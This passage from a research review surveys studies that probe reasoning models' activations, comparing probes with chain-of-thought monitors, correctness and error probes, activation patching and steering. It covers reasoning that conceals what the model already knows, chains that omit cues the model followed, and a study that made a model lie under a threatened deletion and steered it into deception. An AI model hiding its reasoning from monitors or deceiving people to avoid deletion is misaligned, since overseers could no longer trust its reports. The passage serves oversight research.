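On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were far ahead of the monitor from the beginning. On a history question about the term "New World Order", for example, the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% as soon as R1 had read the question. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

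They measured performativity by comparing how fast the accuracy of each method rose along the chain. If $A(t)$ is a method's accuracy after a share $t$ of the chain, the rate is the average of

$$\left|\frac{dA_{\text{probe}}}{dt} - \frac{dA_{\text{monitor}}}{dt}\right|$$

| Performativity rate | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
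| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe's lead only shrinks along the chain, this average equals the amount by which it shrinks. A probe that stays at 90% while the monitor climbs from 50% to 90% gives a rate of 0.4. A lead of 40 points that never closed would give a rate of 0, so a low rate alone doesn't prove that the text reveals as much as the activations. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy curves do support that conclusion, because all three methods started near chance and rose together. The contrast between easy and hard questions is weaker in GPT-OSS. The monitor was told to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, and a monitor more willing to guess would have reduced the measured gap.

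The probe could detect larger models' answers earlier in the chain of thought. In four Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason from R1's outputs, its average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion. It reached 88% for R1, but R1 was also trained differently, so size may not explain that last increase.

Some of the chain of thought reflects changes in the model's internal answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for points where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden insight. In the 215 of 522 MMLU chains where the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that, these points were less than half as frequent as in the other chains (0.020 per step against 0.045). In a question about Python, the probe's top answer at first fitted Python 2, and changed when R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3. But the timing was inconsistent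 across datasets, as R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump in the probe's confidence on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond.

In the paper's detailed results for R1, stopping once the probe was 95% confident cut tokens by 68% on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence cut them by 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both thresholds kept 97% of the original accuracy. The savings reported in the abstract are up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

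Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on the model's own final letter, whether right or wrong, so it predicts what the model will say, which may be wrong. Early in R1's MMLU chains, when the probe disagreed with the answer R1 gave if forced to respond at that point, the forced answer was the better predictor of the final one. R1 could therefore already have given the answer if asked, so the gap here is between the activations and the text of the chain, rather than an inability to output the answer.

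### A readable answer and a decision

A probe might succeed by detecting the next word rather than the final answer. A chain of thought that compares options has to name them, and just before each name, the activations must contain what the model needs to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two signals by training two probes of the same form at the same positions, one to predict which option the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer.

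They first used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B solved them by writing out its reasoning because the prompt asked it to, with its thinking mode off. Han and colleagues kept the correct solutions and took activations just before the text first named a wrong candidate, provided that it had not yet named the right one. The next name and the final answer therefore always differed. Their measure, the emission gap, subtracts what guessing would achieve with $K$ candidates:

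$$\Delta = \left[\text{accuracy}_{\text{next}} - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{accuracy}_{\text{final}} - \tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

The next name is never the right answer here, so a guesser has one fewer candidate to choose from. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, 73.2 percentage points above the 23.4% expected from guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, 3.5 points above the 18.6% expected from guessing. The gap between these two margins is about 70 points, compared with 57.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

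The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. It was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. The probe could detect a faint signal, since it reached 32% when Han and colleagues added an artificial one for the right answer to the activations. It could still have missed a natural signal in another form.

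They also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with the activations before another candidate's name. The model then named the second candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. This test was exploratory, and an attempt to steer the final answer directly failed its own check, so the study doesn't establish what causes the final answer.

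The result was the opposite in a setting closer to Reasoning Theater. This experiment ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 467 MMLU questions and used an attention probe over the whole chain so far. The final answer was much easier to read than the next letter, with probes beating their baselines by 63 points and 23 points respectively. Even before the chain had mentioned any option, the advantage for the final answer was 40 points. The model, task, positions and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes did not train properly.

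The objection therefore doesn't overturn Boppana and colleagues' finding that MMLU answers are readable early, but it does undermine the inference that the model has already decided by then. A model can lean strongly towards an option and change course later, as R1 did on the Python question, and a good probe would detect the lean whether or not the model kept to it.

On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The coming mistake was therefore easy to decode from the activations, though a probe trained to predict the correct answer might have found that answer there too.

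### Whether the chain is on the right track

Detecting errors requires a correctness probe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained such probes on the answers a reasoning model reaches along the way. They split each chain wherever words like "wait" and "alternatively" signaled a change of course, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer in each part and judge whether it was correct. The probe predicted that judgment from the last-layer activation at the end of the part. It was a small neural network, but a linear probe worked equally well for many models.

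The six models were QwQ-32B and five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs. On maths problems and logic puzzles, most probes had an AUROC above 0.7. The best exceeded 0.9, but on a test with only 104 intermediate answers from 25 competition problems. The probes were well calibrated overall, but on the competition problems the calibration error was 0.13 for the 32B Qwen model and 0.14 for the 1.5B one, higher than the paper's summary, which puts it below 0.1.

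The probes transferred well between two sets of ordinary maths problems. For the 8B Llama model, a probe trained on school maths scored 0.80 on the harder MATH set, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on MATH. The school-maths probe scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles. Probes applied to competition problems could still rank the answers, with AUROCs of 0.69–0.81, but their calibration error rose to 0.25–0.31. A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore often stop at the wrong time.

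When the Llama model ended its reasoning at the first intermediate answer with a probe score above 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but don't use this information efficiently. The experiment shows that the model kept writing after the probe could predict that its answer was probably correct. But the probe was trained on about 1,000 labelled problems, so some of its ability to identify when to stop may come from those labels.

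*ChainSearch* criticises this study for using only the last layer, where the model has already finished nearly all its computation, and for dropping chains that ran too long. In its own run of the set-up, with a 7B model on the 2025 competition problems, 57% of the chains went past 10,000 tokens. It also notes that MATH was public before these models were trained, so a probe may partly detect memorised problems.

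David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the model would succeed with an AUROC of 0.84. But the model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a classifier given only a problem's group would already score 0.77. Within the groups, the probe scored 0.77 and 0.72, and part of that may also reflect differences in difficulty. David also stopped every chain at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so the chains counted as wrong may often have been unfinished.

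Comparing two attempts at the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6B reasoning model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe predicted whether attempts at logic puzzles would succeed from the activations for their first 48 tokens, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Across different questions, the probe scored 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its words. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, that confidence combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did.

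When one attempt at a question was right and another wrong, the probe gave the right one the higher score 74% of the time. This is better than chance, but the sample was only 73 pairs. A separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the early signal can be found in the written text without the activations. On school maths, the same comparison was inconclusive.

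Kirin's audit of an earlier version of the test shows how easily such probes can benefit from a leaked answer. That version cut each attempt just before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but in 56% of the attempts that gave a usable answer, the remaining text already stated the correct conclusion.

### Right answers from chains that went wrong

A correctness probe can flag a bad chain of thought but cannot supply the right answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used activation patching to look for that answer in two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These models write a chain only when asked, so the results may not apply to models trained to reason.

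In one study, researchers gave a model each school maths problem twice, once asking it to reason step by step and once asking for only the answer. They then copied the activation at one token of the chain of thought into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. Llama solved 8.7% of the problems when asked for only the answer and 84.6% with a chain of thought. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such patch led to the right answer, including nearly all the problems that Llama had got wrong with a chain of thought.

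This last figure is less impressive than it sounds. A chain of 180 tokens allows nearly 3,000 patches, and someone has to know the right answer to pick out the one that worked. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the activations in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still succeeded. With thousands of attempts per problem, even random vectors could solve many problems at least once. The average patch's success rate is a better guide. In Llama, it was 20–31%, depending on the layer, compared with 8.7% for the direct prompt.

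The patches may also have restarted the reasoning rather than transferred the answer. They worked best when they came from early in the chain, and from verbs (42%) rather than the numbers in a calculation (13%). Patches from words often led the model to write out a new solution. So an activation from a failed chain can lead the model to the right answer without containing it.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks in a second study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They called an activation "recovering" if patching it in gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. Linear probes separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. For each question, they then averaged the recovering activations, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and turned the direct prompt's last activation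 to point in the resulting direction.

| Average accuracy on 25 tasks (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Chain of thought | 69 | 77 |
| Direct, turned towards the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Direct, turned towards the question's failed activations | 9 | 16 |
| Direct, turned towards the average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |

The models reached 85% and 86% with about 19 tokens per question, a tenth of what the chains needed. But the method uses the correct answers to decide which activations count as recovering, so the direction can carry information from the answer key. The last row supports this reading, since the benefit disappeared when the questions shared a direction. The study shows that one change to one activation can be enough to produce a right answer, but not that the model could find that change by itself.

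### A mistake planted in earlier steps

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the model's reply at one step with a wrong value, so they knew exactly where the error was. Some values were off by one, some were ten times too large, and others came from adding where the problem required multiplying. The model then had to continue from the wrong value.

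A linear probe distinguished contexts with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985–0.994 in all five set-ups. It scored almost as well when Goel and colleagues tested it on problems held out from its training data, and above 0.91 on types of error it had not been trained on, so it had not just memorised particular wrong numbers. But its score did not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47–0.53). None of the replies in the four chat set-ups expressed doubt.

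Goel and colleagues describe this as "knowing but not saying". But the probe that failed to predict the outcome was one they had trained to detect errors. It was trained to give every planted error a high score, harmful or not, so nothing in its training taught it to score the harmful ones higher. A probe trained on the outcomes might have done better. The models also solved only 23–31% of the problems without planted errors, so the planted errors were not the main reason for wrong answers. When the model redid the corrupted step, the share of problems the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve.

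One of the models, Qwen3-4B, ran both with and without its thinking mode:

| Qwen3-4B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the planted error, AUROC | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Predicting a spoiled answer, AUROC | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on clean problems | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy with a planted error | 27.9% | 1.2% |

The paper concludes that a chain of thought widens the gap. This inference is weak, because thinking also halved accuracy on problems that contained no error. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, reasoning first raised a much smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy from 50% to 90%, so something about the paper's set-up may have kept its model from reasoning normally or giving a usable answer.

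The comparison is even weaker evidence about training, because both modes use the same weights and differ only in prompt format. The probe also used activations from the prompt, before the model had written any of its chain of thought, so one would expect nearly identical detection scores.

### Steering a model that reasons

Attempts to steer reasoning models have mostly targeted deception or the chain of thought itself, rather than a truth direction learned from plain facts. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, come closest because they used Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements. They asked a reasoning model about each statement under two prompts, one that threatened the model with deletion if it told the truth and one that contained no threat. They subtracted the activations at the end of one prompt from those at the end of the other and took the main direction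 along which these differences varied.

The direction detected deception with 89% accuracy. Adding it to the model's activations on prompts that didn't instruct it to lie produced deception in 40% of cases. So changing activations can make a reasoning model say false things, as it can with chat models. But every pair of prompts differed in the threat as well as in the model's honesty, so the direction may represent the threat. Steering a model towards falsehood is also a different task from correcting an honest mistake.

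Some studies have improved accuracy by steering how much a model reflects or switches between approaches, according to *ChainSearch*. Steering along directions for correctness itself has not worked so far. In the *ChainSearch* experiments, it rarely corrected an answer, even though probes at the end of a chain predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Steering at more points mainly made more right answers wrong. The model had only three million parameters, which allowed the researchers to test many more places and directions than they could in a large one. Kirin had no more success steering Ouro, another small model, along a direction that also predicted correctness well.

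Changing what the chain discloses is easier. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen and Cox (2026) gave three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters questions that contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The models sometimes followed the cue without mentioning it. With steering, they followed the cue about as often as before but mentioned it more often when they did.

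A step can also appear in the chain of thought without affecting the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls such steps decorative. It identifies a direction in the model's activations that changes whether the model uses a written step to compute its answer. This suggests that the activations at a step partly determine whether its text affects the result.

Probes can detect some influences that the chain of thought leaves out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompt or added distracting text, then measured how the forecasts changed. Changes in a probe's score tracked changes in the forecast (rank correlation 0.565) much better than changes in the written reasoning did (0.215). In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning did not, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of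 the time. The researchers had trained this probe to predict whether answers were correct, with a modest AUROC of 0.747. Its tracking of the forecast suggests that it was partly working as an answer probe.

### Base, chat and reasoning versions

To test whether reasoning training changes a model's internal signal, researchers need versions of the model from before and after that training. Zhang and colleagues compared two related models: R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on R1's long chains of thought, and the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On MATH, correctness probes worked much better on the reasoning model, even when the probes for both models only had to predict whether the final answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains improved the model's ability to check itself.

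That is possible, but the two models were trained separately from Llama's base model. They also made different mistakes in texts of very different length. A long chain may contain several attempts that agree or disagree with one another, which gives a probe more evidence even if the model represents its own errors no better. Having both models read the same solutions would remove the differences in mistakes and length.

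Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a single model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints of training with verifiable rewards on school maths. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained probes to detect them. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no reliable trend. Meanwhile, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

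They did find a change at the token where the model gives its final answer. At that token, a probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it did little better than chance on the reasoning steps. This fits the view that training with verifiable rewards mainly changes how a model gets from what it already represents to an answer. But the probe may be detecting any change in how answers are written, including their format. And because accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, the training had little opportunity to change the detection of mistakes.

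Boppana and colleagues cite a comparison by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, which also suggests that reasoning models reuse what they learned in pretraining. Du and colleagues applied a base model's truth direction unchanged to chat models, first as a probe and then as a steering vector. None of the comparisons above does this for a reasoning model. Such a test would also have to measure the direction's effect before the chain of thought begins and after it ends, since a shift that reverses an immediate verdict may no longer do so after a thousand tokens of reasoning.
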